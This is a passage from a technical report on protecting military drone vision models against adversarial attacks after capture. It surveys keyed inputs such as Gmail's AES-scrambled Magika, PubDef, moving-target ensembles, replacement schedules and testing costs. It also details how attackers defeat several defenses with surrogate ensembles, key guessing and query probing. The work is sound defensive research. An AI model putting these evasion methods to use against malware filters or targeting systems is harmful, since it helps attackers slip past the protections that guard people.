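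If an army finds its model in an opponent's hands, perhaps inside one of the opponent's drones, it may also want to know which copy was stolen. Developers can prepare by training each copy to give its own pattern of odd answers to a few secret test inputs. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studies the problem for models that many parties train together, describes the standard way of embedding such marks as inherently vulnerable to collusion. Merging several leaked copies can remove the marks that identify them. Codes designed to resist collusion can help by leaving evidence against at least one colluder. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose the same kind of code for attractors but leave building it to later work.

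## Hiding a secret key or preprocessing step inside each model

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military system should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) applied this principle to neural networks in *Sitatapatra*. Developers can publish the design, the training method and even one trained copy, as long as the model they deploy processes its input in a way that depends on a secret key. An attacker can train any number of surrogates but must guess the key for each.

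The attractors of Zhang, Xu and colleagues also depend on a secret, but they are added to a finished model, and an opponent with the software could remove them. Developers train a keyed model with the key in place, so there is no shared original model for an opponent to recover.

### The file-type classifier in Gmail

The best-documented case is Gmail's malware filter, which checks attachments for signs of known malware and then sends each file to a scanner that specializes in its type, such as PDF or Windows program. A small neural network called Magika helps identify the type. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied whether an attacker could make Magika misidentify a harmful file so that it goes to the wrong scanner. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was running it with the same parameters, so anyone who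 downloaded the public copy had white-box access to part of Gmail's filter.

The researchers made Magika misclassify 90 percent of files of seven common types by changing 13 bytes in each, without damaging the files. So few bytes are enough because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, the middle and the end. With Gmail's permission, the team then sent an altered malicious PDF to their own account, and it arrived. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect and removed its file extension, because Gmail also uses extensions to choose a scanner.

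### Changes the attacker could copy

Nasr and colleagues tested several ways to replace the public model with a private one that differs from it. They used 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognized. They assumed that the attacker knows how the defense works, has similar training data and can train surrogate models, but doesn't have the private model's parameters or secrets.

When the same network was retrained from a new random starting point, an attack that changed 10 bytes succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a white-box attacker, who has the exact parameters. But an attacker can also retrain the network to make surrogates. The success rate rose toward the white-box level as the attacker used more surrogates with different starting points to build the attack.

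Changing the number and size of the network's layers forced an attacker with a single surrogate to alter more bytes. Training surrogates of many different shapes let the attacker avoid much of this increase.

The researchers also hid which bytes the private model reads by shifting the three segments and changing their lengths. Attacks built on a single surrogate did much worse, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen segments succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The attacker could also reduce the computation needed by sending test files to the private model and using its answers to narrow down the segments' locations.

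Adversarial training failed in a different way. Nasr and colleagues trained the private model on files altered to fool the public one, with 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes. The model resisted attacks that changed up to about as many bytes as it had trained on, but larger attacks succeeded nearly every time. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99 percent to 97 percent with 10-byte training and to below 90 percent with 15-byte training. Those error rates are too high for a filter that handles billions of emails.

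The last of the failed defenses, similarity unpairing, comes from Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. They considered companies that keep a large model on a server and publish a compressed version for phones. An army would be in the same position if it ran a large model at a ground station and a small copy of it on each drone. The phone version makes an excellent surrogate, so Hong and colleagues continued training it for a short time to minimize

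cross-entropy + λ × cosine between the two models' gradients

The first term keeps the published model accurate, and the second turns its gradients away from those of the server model. The server model does not change.

Hong and colleagues measured the damage from a transferred attack as a share of the damage from an attack built directly on the server model. For a full-sized ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, unpairing cut this share from 100 to 9 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 91 percent. With λ set ten times higher, accuracy fell to 72 percent and the share rose to 86 percent. For a version compressed to 8-bit numbers, unpairing cut the share to 31 percent on CIFAR-10 but only to 91 percent on ImageNet, which has larger pictures. Hong and colleagues suggest that longer training might improve the ImageNet result.

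In the Magika study, unpairing the private model from Google's public one made attacks built on the public model less effective, without noticeably reducing accuracy. But the attacker could use the same training to make more surrogates, and needed to change fewer bytes as the number of surrogates grew. The unpairing penalty separates the private model only from the public one, so surrogates the attacker trains can still share the private model's weaknesses.

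### One round of encryption

An attacker who trains enough surrogates can imitate a new starting point, a hidden offset or an unpaired gradient. Nasr and colleagues looked for a way to process the input that had far more possible settings. They chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher whose shortest keys have 2¹²⁸ possible values.

AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks over several rounds. Each round replaces every byte according to a fixed table, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with part of the key. A change to a single input byte affects four bytes of the block after one standard round and all 16 after two. Normal encryption with the shortest keys takes ten rounds, but Nasr and colleagues used only one.

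Each model encrypts its 1,536 input bytes before the network reads them, both in training and in use. With a given key, the same 16 bytes always turn into the same encrypted block, so if files of one type all begin with the same characters, the network can still learn to recognize the encrypted beginning. A network with a different key learns a different encrypted form, so a change that misleads one network produces different bytes inside the other. More rounds of encryption lowered accuracy considerably, and so did a mode of AES in which each block also depends on the blocks before it.

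To test the defense, the researchers gave an attacker 512 surrogates, each trained with its own key and starting point on similar data. The attacker searched for changes that fooled all of them, then tried the altered files on the private model. With 50 bytes changed, the attack succeeded 20 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues suspect that some of these successes were ordinary errors, since changing many bytes at random also makes the model misclassify files. The encryption adds less than a microsecond per file, and Gmail now uses the defense.

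The claim for this defense is only that having the public copy no longer helps an attacker. An attacker who obtains both the key and the parameters can include the encryption in his calculations and attack the model directly. An attacker with neither can still get past the defense by making many queries. Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker working on the target itself did better than one transferring attacks from surrogates. Attacks from unrelated models might still transfer too.

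The team that designed the defense also tested it. One member, Nicholas Carlini, had helped break many earlier defenses, and the team tested the other remedies against attackers who adapted to them. An outside group may still find a better attack.

### Training a private model against public ones

Developers can also train a private model to resist attacks built on the surrogates that an attacker is most likely to use. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker builds the attack on a public model, cannot train a model of their own, and cannot query the target many times.

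They began with a version of the random-choice defense. They trained four private models, each to resist attacks from one public model, and calculated the best probabilities for choosing among them at random. Against the attacker's best response, this defense classified 73 percent of attacked pictures correctly. A single private model trained against all four public models did better, classifying between 90 and 96 percent correctly, depending on which public model the attacker used.

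The final method trains one model on pictures altered to fool a few public models. These pictures do not depend on the model in training, so developers can prepare them in advance, and Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes about half as long as ordinary adversarial training. They trained their CIFAR-10 model against four public models. One of the four had ordinary training, two had different kinds of adversarial training, and one was trained on blurred and otherwise degraded pictures. Leaving out the model trained on degraded pictures lowered accuracy under attack by 32 points. Using all 24 public models in the study instead of four raised accuracy under attack by about one point and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about the same amount.

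The table gives percent accuracy on ordinary pictures and under the most successful of 264 attacks (11 methods on each of the 24 public models). Sitawarin and colleagues combined the older ensemble methods with adversarial training, but lacked the computing power to train those ensembles on ImageNet.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
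| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| DVERGE ensemble | 87.6 | 59.6 | | |
| TRS ensemble | 86.9 | 66.7 | | |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

PubDef loses almost no accuracy on ordinary pictures and resists these attacks far better than the alternatives. It also did well against attack methods and public models not used in its training. Attacks that combined four public models did no better than the best attack from a single model. The tests date from 2023, though, and attacks that transfer better, like the strongest in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, might succeed more often.

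PubDef stops protecting a model when the attacker has more access than the defense was designed for. An attacker with the private model's parameters cut accuracy on attacked pictures to zero, and one with 1,000 queries cut it to 9 percent on CIFAR-10. Adding random noise to each input raised the 9 percent to between 76 and 80 percent, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 4 to 7 points. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that PubDef only suits models whose parameters stay secret, and that a well-financed attacker could probably train his own surrogate. The failed adversarial training of Magika closely resembled PubDef, since that private model was also trained on attacks built on a public one.

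An army whose developers start from a published model could use PubDef to make that model less useful to an opponent. The method does not cover a state that can collect its own pictures of the army's vehicles.

### Scrambling pictures with a key

Nasr and colleagues do not know whether encrypting the input would work on harder tasks. They suspect that it suits Magika because file types differ so clearly. Many file types always have the same characters in the same place, but two images of the same truck almost never have exactly the same pixels. Each 16-byte AES block holds just over five color pixels. If camera noise shifts one brightness value in a block by one step, one round of AES changes four of the block's 16 values. The network could therefore receive almost unrelated inputs from two successive frames of a parked truck.

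Research on images has used gentler scrambling. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) divide each image into small square blocks and apply the same secret change inside every block. The blocks stay in place, which preserves the image's overall layout. An earlier method shuffled pixels across the whole image, and AprilPyone and Kiya measured its accuracy on unaltered images at only 65 percent on CIFAR-10 and 10 percent on ImageNet.

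They tried three changes: shuffling the values within the block, inverting half of them (so that dark becomes light), and replacing half of them with encrypted codes from a lookup table. The attacker had the network's parameters and knew the method, but had to use his own key. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent. The first number is accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the second is the success rate of a 50-step attack that could change each brightness value by at most 8 out of 255.

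| Block size in pixels | Shuffling | Inverting | Encrypting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 94.5 / 9.8 | 95.3 / 9.6 | 93.7 / 1.8 |
| 4 × 4 | 91.8 / 3.3 | 93.4 / 4.6 | 92.3 / 2.0 |
| 8 × 8 | 85.1 / 4.0 | 91.5 / 84.3 | 92.0 / 1.4 |
| 16 × 16 | 76.2 / 3.4 | 92.7 / 99.0 | 91.4 / 1.6 |

An unprotected network scored 95.5 percent on ordinary pictures and 0 percent under this attack. Encryption with 4 × 4 blocks gave 91.5 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 46 percent for an adversarially trained network. On ImageNet, the encrypted version was right on 72 percent of ordinary pictures and 71 percent of attacked ones.

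These figures depend on the attacker not having the key. An attacker with the key can alter the transformed picture, then exactly reverse the shuffling or inversion to get an altered version of the original. Liao and colleagues had attacked networks trained on flipped and rotated pictures this way. The encrypted version leaves half of the values in each block unchanged, so an attacker with the key could attack that half using ordinary gradients.

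Guessing the key may be easier than it sounds. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) gives the number of keys for shuffling n values as n!, which is about 10⁶¹ for the 48 values in a 4 × 4 color block. But if the key instead selects which half of the 12 values in a 2 × 2 block to invert, there are only 924 possibilities. An attacker with the network's parameters could try them all on ordinary pictures and keep the one that makes the network accurate. Even when there are too many keys to try, he may be able to improve a guess a few positions at a time, if a nearly correct key gives nearly correct answers. But AprilPyone and Kiya, who tested attackers who guess the key, argue that finding one close to the right key is not easy.

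The later paper *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reports that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier keyed defense. It proposes hiding the key in the step where a network turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers, and using several secret versions of that step so that the model can choose among them at random. The random choice adds protection, but it also brings the weaknesses of randomized defenses.

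A larger budget helps the attacker even without the key. With a budget of 32 brightness steps out of 255, the encrypted 4 × 4 version's accuracy fell to 65 percent.

Shumailov and colleagues place the key deeper in the network. The key sets a range for the signals passing between layers, and training penalizes the network when signals leave that range. Ordinary pictures then rarely push signals out of range, and the network raises an alarm when an input does. One of their keys is the rule 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, where x is a signal, which requires positive signals to stay below 0.28. A second key, 0.1x² − x + 2 < 3, allows positive signals up to 10.9. The key also sets random factors that strengthen or weaken groups of signals.

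They built attacks on a ResNet-18 with the first key and tested them on one with the second. Under a strong Carlini–Wagner attack, the second network classified only 21 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its alarm went off on 96 percent. Weaker attacks were a bigger problem because they set off the alarm less often. Under a one-step attack with a perturbation budget of 0.1 (about 26 out of 255 pixel levels), the network classified 30 percent correctly and raised an alarm on 20 percent. At least 49 percent of the images therefore fooled the second network without raising an alarm.

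Similar keys gave little protection. On handwritten digits, attacks built on a network with the rule 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6, which caps positive signals at 0.22, transferred almost completely to a network with a cap of 0.28. There are therefore far fewer useful keys than possible formulas.

### What a key is worth after a capture

Google keeps Gmail's key and private parameters on its own servers, but a drone carries its own into enemy territory. If every drone has the same key, one successful extraction exposes the whole fleet, just as it would if the drones ran identical models with no key.

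Giving each drone a different key gives it its own variant of the model. The useful comparison is with variants that developers train separately without keys, and the Magika study comes close to making it. Separate training alone became less effective as the attacker trained more surrogates, while attacks using 512 surrogates with different keys still failed four times out of five against a model with an unseen key. Those surrogates resemble an opponent's collection of captured drones, although an opponent is unlikely to capture 512. For identifying file types, a per-platform key therefore adds a good deal of protection beyond separate training. The image experiments include no comparable test, since the attacker usually worked with one keyed network or with guessed keys.

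A key is easier to protect than a whole secret model because it is small. A 128-bit key is only 16 bytes, so engineers could store it in a tamper-resistant chip that erases it when someone opens the case. The opponent would then have the parameters but not the key. AprilPyone and Kiya assumed the same situation, and adaptive attacks later got around their defense. One round of AES is also far too weak to protect a secret from someone who can see the encrypted output. An opponent with the parameters can test guesses at the key against the network's accuracy, whereas Gmail's attacker sees only what the filter does with his file.

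Shumailov and colleagues thought it impractical to give every unit its own key when the devices sell for a few dollars. They suggested a separate key for each bank that buys security cameras, and several dozen families of keys for the mass market, as some makers of pay-TV smartcards do. If an army spread 40 keys evenly over its 200 drones, each new key an opponent extracted would directly expose five drones. Every key requires its own round of training, because a network works properly only with the key it learned. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, consider it infeasible to train many such classifiers from scratch, so they adapt one pretrained network to each key. They report accuracy more than 10 percent higher than that of earlier keyed models on both ordinary and attacked pictures. But the models then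 share a pretrained base, and Hsu and colleagues found that much of the damage from an attack carried over between classifiers built that way.

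## Replacing fielded models over time

Secret keys and per-platform variants stop working once an opponent has captured enough drones or trained enough surrogates. The army can respond by replacing its models, and can do this on a schedule without waiting for evidence of an attack. How much replacement helps depends on how quickly the opponent can repeat his work and how often his old attack still succeeds against the new model.

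### Why a fixed model eventually fails

*A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019), an essay without experimental results, makes the case for models that keep changing. Researchers usually test a model on randomly chosen pictures, each altered by an attacker. But a real opponent can submit unaltered pictures until the model misclassifies one, then submit that picture repeatedly. A CIFAR-10 classifier that is wrong on 2 percent of unaltered pictures will make its first mistake after about 50 tries. If the opponent has 10,000 tries, a fixed classifier gets about 99.5 percent of them wrong. To keep that figure down to 5 percent, it could misclassify only about one unaltered picture in 10,000.

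Adversarial training does not help here, because it does not reduce mistakes on ordinary images. Choosing at random with fixed odds doesn't help either, because once attackers find an input that the system gets wrong more often than right, they can repeat it and succeed more than half the time. Goodfellow calls any fixed model a "sitting duck", even one that behaves randomly.

Goodfellow's simplest example of a changing model is a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to answer when it sees one again. This stops an opponent from reusing a picture, but one with his own copy of the model could collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance and use each of them once. Goodfellow hopes for a model that changes so unpredictably that an opponent who knows everything about it on one day soon knows very little. He also notes that an accurate model has to keep its decision boundary close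 to the true one, which limits how far the boundary can move.

### Making new models on the vehicle

*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) describes fMTD, a system in which each vehicle makes its own replacement models. It is designed to resist an attacker who has the factory model and the training data. After delivery, the vehicle's computer makes 20 copies of the factory model, adds random noise to the parameters of each copy, and retrains it until its accuracy stops improving. The random numbers stay on the vehicle, so no two vehicles have the same models. The computer can make more models whenever it is idle, for example while an electric car charges overnight.

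All 20 models classify each picture, and the system uses the majority answer. If the models disagree too much, the system treats the picture as a possible attack and can ask a person to classify it.

Retraining a noisy copy took 11 to 18 passes through the data, compared with 22 to 44 for a new model trained from scratch. Making 20 models for German road signs took 45 minutes on an Nvidia Jetson board, from the same product line as the processor in the V2U drone. Running the models one after another and stopping once enough of them agree can also save time. This used three to eight models per picture on average and took 20 to 50 percent of the time needed to run all 20 together.

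Attacks built on the factory model fooled a newly trained model of the same design 7 percent of the time on handwritten digits and road signs, and 17 percent on CIFAR-10. With 20 retrained copies and enough noise, the majority vote was right on 98 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and road signs. The alarm was less reliable. When any disagreement among the copies triggered it, more than a fifth of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures set it off. On road signs, Song and colleagues found a setting that stopped nearly every attack and sent 4 percent of ordinary signs to a person, who they assumed would never make a mistake.

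These results come from a weak test. The attack looked for the smallest change that would fool the factory model, and such changes tend not to transfer. The attack succeeded more often when the researchers allowed larger changes. The researchers also built every attack on the factory model alone. Adaptive attackers could follow the published method to make their own noisy copies, retrain them on the same data, and attack them together. Nasr and colleagues defeated a retrained Magika in much the same way.

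Rashid and Such tested a later version of fMTD, called DeepMTD, on malware. It did badly partly because it makes new models only when it is idle, so it hardly changed during the tests. On a drone, the method also requires the training data to be on board, where an opponent who captures the drone may find it.

*Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for retraining. The vehicle carries a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into all the parameters of a new classifier. Generating a classifier takes a tenth of a millisecond, over a million times faster than retraining, so the vehicle can use a new ensemble for every video frame. The generated road-sign classifiers were 94.6 to 96.9 percent accurate, compared with 96.6 percent for the original.

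An attacker who had the ensemble in use defeated the defense 52 percent of the time when the alarm was set to flag 1.1 percent of ordinary signs, and 37 percent of the time when it flagged 5.2 percent. Against an attacker who had only the training data, the defense stopped 88 to 98 percent of attacks, depending on the method, with about 2 percent false alarms. Two of the four methods were weak to begin with, since they fooled even the attacker's own surrogate less than half the time.

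A captured drone would contain the generator, which doesn't change. Song and colleagues tested an attacker who used the generator to make a surrogate ensemble. This attacker did much worse than one who had the deployed ensemble. But an opponent with the generator can generate thousands of ensembles and look for a pattern that works on most of them. This is how attackers overcame Magika's hidden byte positions. A new ensemble for each frame is in effect a random choice from an enormous but fixed pool, so what the opponent learns about the pool doesn't go out of date.

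### Replacing a pool after a set number of queries

Morphence, which Rashid and Such also tested, keeps a pool of models and replaces it after a fixed number of queries. The second version, described in *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022), trains one base model and makes ten copies with random noise added to the parameters. It retrains each copy on pictures shifted or rotated in a different way, then adversarially trains some of the copies. In the tests, five pools ran one after another, each answering 1,000 queries.

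The first version reports the answer of the most confident model. The second adds a detector that measures how unusual each picture is compared with the training data. It sends unusual pictures to the adversarially trained models and ordinary ones to the rest. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for pools of ten models, nine of them adversarially trained. In the last two columns, the detector flags pictures more unusual than 95 or 90 percent of ordinary ones.

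| Attack | One ordinary model | One adversarially trained model | Morphence | Morphence-2.0 (95) | Morphence-2.0 (90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 75.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 79.4 |
| One step | 20.0 | 36.6 | 38.8 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Many steps | 10.1 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 28.2 | 52.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.3 | 1.3 | 40.9 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Repeated queries | 39.0 | 59.1 | 62.8 | 70.1 | 75.1 |

The attacks could change each brightness value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual limit for color pictures. Amich and colleagues describe the first three attacks as white-box, but the attacker had only the base model, which is never used to answer queries. For Morphence these were therefore transfer attacks, which made the test easier than a white-box one. An attacker with access to the pool could attack its models directly, or look for changes that the detector classifies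 as ordinary, so that the altered pictures go to the one model without adversarial training. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already bypassed ten published detectors of adversarial examples in 2017.

In the experiment most relevant to replacement, Amich and colleagues built adversarial examples by querying the first pool, then submitted the successful ones to the four later pools. About 13 percent still worked on handwritten digits and about 79 percent on CIFAR-10. All the pools come from the same base model, and retraining on shifted and rotated pictures makes the copies only slightly different. In a smaller test with no adversarially trained models, the retraining cut the transfer rate of one-step attacks between CIFAR-10 models from 95 to 86 percent.

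The number of queries is also a poor trigger for replacing models, because the attacker controls it. Rashid and Such submitted the same program up to 10,000 times, watched for changes in the answer, and worked out that Morphence replaced its pool after about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish before the change. Most of the query attacks they tried needed fewer than 150 queries, so an attacker could run several against a single pool. The researchers recommend replacing models at set times or at random.

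A drone whose camera takes 30 pictures a second would also use up a pool limited to 1,000 queries in 33 seconds. Amich and colleagues require the pools in stock to last at least as long as it takes to make a new pool. If that took three hours, the drone would need more than 320 pools in stock, or over 3,200 models, and an opponent who captured it could find them all.

### How long an attack takes to build

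*Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) describes a wargame that measures how long a defense lasts. In each round, the attacker submits a picture, the defender answers with a model picked at random from its pool, and the attacker receives that model's gradient and uses it to alter the picture by one step. The game ends when the defender misclassifies the picture or after 20 rounds. The researchers played 100 games for each pool on CIFAR-10, and the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255.

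| Pool | Average rounds until the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| One ordinary ResNet-18 | 2.3 |
| Three ordinary models of different designs | 4.6 |
| One ordinary and one adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 5.7 |
| One adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 8.4 |
| Three adversarially trained models of different designs | 9.7 |

Adding two more adversarially trained models delayed the attacker by little more than one round, and adding an ordinary model to an adversarially trained one made the defense fail sooner. The averages cover only the games the attacker won, so they understate how long the stronger pools last. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models' gradients are too similar, though they measured this on only one image per test.

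The pool of models in the wargame never changes, so the game does not test replacement. Each round is one step of a calculation and takes a fraction of a second. This suggests that an opponent who has the models can build a digital attack almost immediately, and that most of the delay comes from capturing a drone, extracting its software, and turning the digital pattern into paint that works outdoors.

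### How often to replace a model

Let D be the number of days the opponent needs to obtain a new model and build an attack that always works on it. The army replaces the model every T days, and an attack on the old model works on its successor at transfer rate t. For the first D days after each replacement, the opponent has only his old attack. For the remaining T − D days, his new attack always works. His average success rate is therefore

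[tD + (T − D)] / T

Suppose an army replaces its model every 30 days, the opponent needs 10 days to build an attack on each new model, and until then his old attack works 35 percent of the time. If the new attack always works, he succeeds 78 percent of the time on average. If the army replaces the model every 10 days instead, each new attack is ready only when the model it targets is retired, and his success rate falls to 35 percent.

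The formula can also be written as 1 − (1 − t) × D/T. The benefit is therefore the product of how much the successor differs (1 − t) and the fraction of its service life that passes before the new attack is ready (D/T). The table uses D = 10 and includes the two transfer rates that Amich and colleagues measured between pools. Those rates come from small images and one kind of attack, so they only illustrate the range.

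| Transfer rate to the successor | Replaced every 30 days | Every 15 days | Every 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (handwritten digits) | 71% | 42% | 13% |
| 35% (example) | 78% | 57% | 35% |
| 79% (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 86% | 79% |

At a transfer rate of 79 percent, tripling the pace of replacement lowers the attacker's success by only 14 points. If old attacks work equally well on all later models, replacing the model more often than every D days brings no further benefit, because the attacker is already relying entirely on old attacks. Replacement therefore helps only if it keeps pace with the attacker and the new models differ substantially from the old ones.

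The formula is optimistic, partly because it assumes that the whole fleet changes on the same day. Suppose the model is replaced every 10 days, but each update reaches the drones evenly over six days and the opponent gets hold of one of the first updated drones. The average drone then loses three of its ten protected days. With a transfer rate of 35 percent, the opponent's success rate rises from 35 to about 55 percent.

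The average also assumes that the opponent attacks equally often every day. If he is planning an offensive, he can wait until the new attack is ready and then use it on every truck at once. With a 30-day cycle and D = 10, he has 20 days in each cycle when the attack always works. Replacing models every 30 days gives almost no protection against such an opponent, so the army has to replace them at least every D days.

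D and t are also unlikely to stay the same. The opponent learns from the first extraction how to do the next one, so D should shrink. Every retired model he has obtained also becomes another surrogate. After a year of replacement every 10 days, he could have 36 of them, all trained by the same developers for the same task. More surrogates generally make attacks transfer better, so t may rise over time if the army makes each successor by lightly retraining the last one.

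### Keeping models in reserve

Electronic warfare has long had a similar practice. Armed forces keep some radar and radio settings, such as particular frequencies or signal patterns, unused until war so that an enemy can't record them and prepare jammers in peacetime. The US Department of Defense calls these wartime reserve modes. Its definition covers features of sensors, communications and weapons that an enemy could exploit or neutralize if it knew about them in advance.

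An army could likewise train several recognition models and field only one of them in peacetime. An opponent who has studied the fielded model for years can start the war with an attack that always works against it, but if the army switches to a reserve model, his D days begin only when that model first flies. The army would have to keep the reserve models off the drones until it needs them, since capturing one drone that carried all of them would reveal them all. Each model also stops being secret soon after its first use. If D is 10 days, five reserve models would cover the first 50 days of a war.

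The comparison with radar is imperfect because an attack built on one model often works on another that has never been fielded, whereas a jammer built for one frequency may do nothing to a radar on another. The reserve models would therefore need to differ from the fielded ones in architecture, training data or sensors, and the army would probably have to retrain them as new vehicles and camouflage appear.

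Since 2022, drone makers in Ukraine have repeatedly changed radio frequencies and control software to get around jamming. This shows that updates can reach a front line during a war. But makers can change a drone's radio without replacing its vision model, so these changes aren't evidence of how often anyone replaces vision models.

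## What it costs to build, test and maintain many variants

Reserve models, per-platform variants and frequent replacement require an army to build and maintain more models. Computing is usually the cheapest part. Testing costs much more, because good results for one variant are weak evidence about another if the two fail differently. The army also has to track which drone carries which model.

### Training and storage

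Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured the training time and storage needed for each extra copy of VGG-19, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Training a new copy took about 3,800 seconds on a Tesla V100 server GPU, and storing it took 78 megabytes. At that rate, one GPU could train eight variants in 8.4 hours, or a separate model for each of 200 drones in just under nine days. All 200 models would fit in 16 gigabytes. Rewriting one trained network with attractors needed no further training and added 2 kilobytes per copy. Shuffling the network's scores added no storage.

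A military detector would take more computing to train, since CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide. But even if training took a hundred times as long, ten processors could produce eight variants in three and a half days. Data may be a tighter limit than computing. In experiments by Andreina and colleagues, ensemble members trained on separate slices of one dataset were much less accurate on ordinary pictures, so an army that wants its variants to learn from different data may have to collect more of it.

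The compute needed to train variants separately grows in proportion to their number. For joint training it grows roughly with the square of that number, since three variants give six combinations of attacked and answering model and eight give 56. Abdelnabi and Fritz reduced this work for sets of five or more by drawing three models at a time, but larger sets still took longer to train. Sets of three or four models needed 75 passes through the data, and sets of seven or eight needed 130.

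Drawing three models at a time also weakens the training. In a set of eight, any given pair is drawn together in only 3 of every 28 steps. Over 130 passes, the two models in a pair therefore train against each other for the equivalent of about 14 passes, compared with 75 in a set of three. This may be one reason attacks transferred more often in the larger sets.

Hardening every variant used to be slow. Abdelnabi and Fritz cite 80 hours for the original method of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Later researchers cut that to 10 hours and then to a few minutes.

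### Running several models on one drone

A drone that carries a single variant needs no more computing power than one that carries the standard model. A drone that picks variants at random also runs only one model per picture, but it has to store the whole pool and either keep it in memory or load each model when needed.

Voting takes more computation because every model must process each picture. Zhang, Xu and colleagues' network took 3.5 milliseconds per picture on the server processor, so running eight of them in turn would take 28 milliseconds and 627 megabytes of memory. That would use most of the 33 milliseconds available per frame from a camera running at 30 frames a second. Attractors add 0.4 milliseconds, or about 11 percent, to a single model's running time.

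These times would be much longer on a drone. A V100 can draw 250 watts or more, while the Jetson Orin modules found in drones draw at most about 60. The pictures are also larger. A 640 by 640 frame, a common input size for detectors, has 400 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture. Stopping a vote as soon as enough models agree, as Song and colleagues did on a Jetson board, saves only part of the extra work.

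Designers can save computing by using smaller models in the ensemble, though these are usually less accurate. They can also run one model all the time and the others only before a strike. This protects against decoys, since the other models check the target. It does little against concealment, because if a pattern hides a truck from the first model, the others never run.

### How many trials each variant needs

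Suppose the army wants to show that a variant fails on fewer than 1 percent of vehicles. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a variant fails 1 percent of the time, the probability that it passes n independent trials without a failure is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 299. So 299 trials without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that a variant's failure rate is below 1 percent. Testing eight variants separately takes 2,392 trials. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, each variant needs 2,995 trials, and eight need 23,960.

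A test that allows no failures also rejects many good variants. A variant with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the allowed rate, passes 299 trials only 74 percent of the time. The chance that eight such variants all pass is 9 percent. The army could instead allow one failure in 473 trials, which gives the same 95 percent confidence. Each good variant then passes 92 percent of the time and all eight pass half the time, but the total for the eight variants rises to 3,784 trials.

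If the army fields whichever variants pass, testing more variants also raises the chance that a bad one passes. If eight variants each fail exactly 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one passes the 299-trial test is about one in three. Keeping that chance to 5 percent takes 503 trials per variant, or 4,024 in all.

### When results can be pooled

If the army only wants to know how often an average drone fails, testers can spread 299 trials over all eight variants in proportion to their numbers in the fleet. Each variant then gets 37 or 38 trials. But a variant that fails 4 percent of the time has a 22 percent chance of completing 37 trials without a failure. A unit that receives this variant would see four times the failure rate the army had accepted, even though the fleet met the standard.

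Variants can share recorded footage more easily than flight tests. All eight models can process the same 299 scenes, and each variant's result is as valid as if it had its own set. The scenes must be independent, since 299 frames of one truck in one video count for little more than a single trial. In a flight test, the model's outputs affect where the drone flies next, so each variant needs its own flights. Faults in the airframe, radio or camera don't depend on the model on board, so testers can pool those results across variants.

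Pooling the models' own errors is harder to justify, because it assumes that the variants make similar mistakes, and the defense works only if they don't. Both conditions can hold if the variants behave alike on ordinary images and differently under attack, but testers would have to show this for each set of variants.

Testers can partly prove that copies made by shuffling scores with a weight of 0.8 give the same answers as the original model. If the two highest scores are s₁ and s₂, the top class keeps a score of at least s₁, and any other class can reach at most s₂ + 0.8s₁. The answer therefore stays the same under every shuffle if s₁ is more than five times s₂. A picture that the original model scores at 90 percent "truck" and 5 percent "ship" gets the same answer from every copy, but the answer for one scored at 80 and 20 percent could change in some copies. Zhang, Xu and colleagues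 found that the gap between the top two scores is almost always very large on unaltered pictures, so testers could run the original model once and check the copies only on the few pictures where the gap is small.

As variants are added, the number of security tests grows faster than the number of accuracy tests. With eight variants, checking whether attacks transfer means trying attacks built on each variant against the other seven, which makes 56 combinations. In a collusion attack, an opponent uses the variants it holds to attack one it lacks. A complete test would need an attack built on every group that leaves out at least one variant, and eight variants form 254 such groups. The tests can be automated, but they need people who can design strong attacks.

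### Rules on changed software

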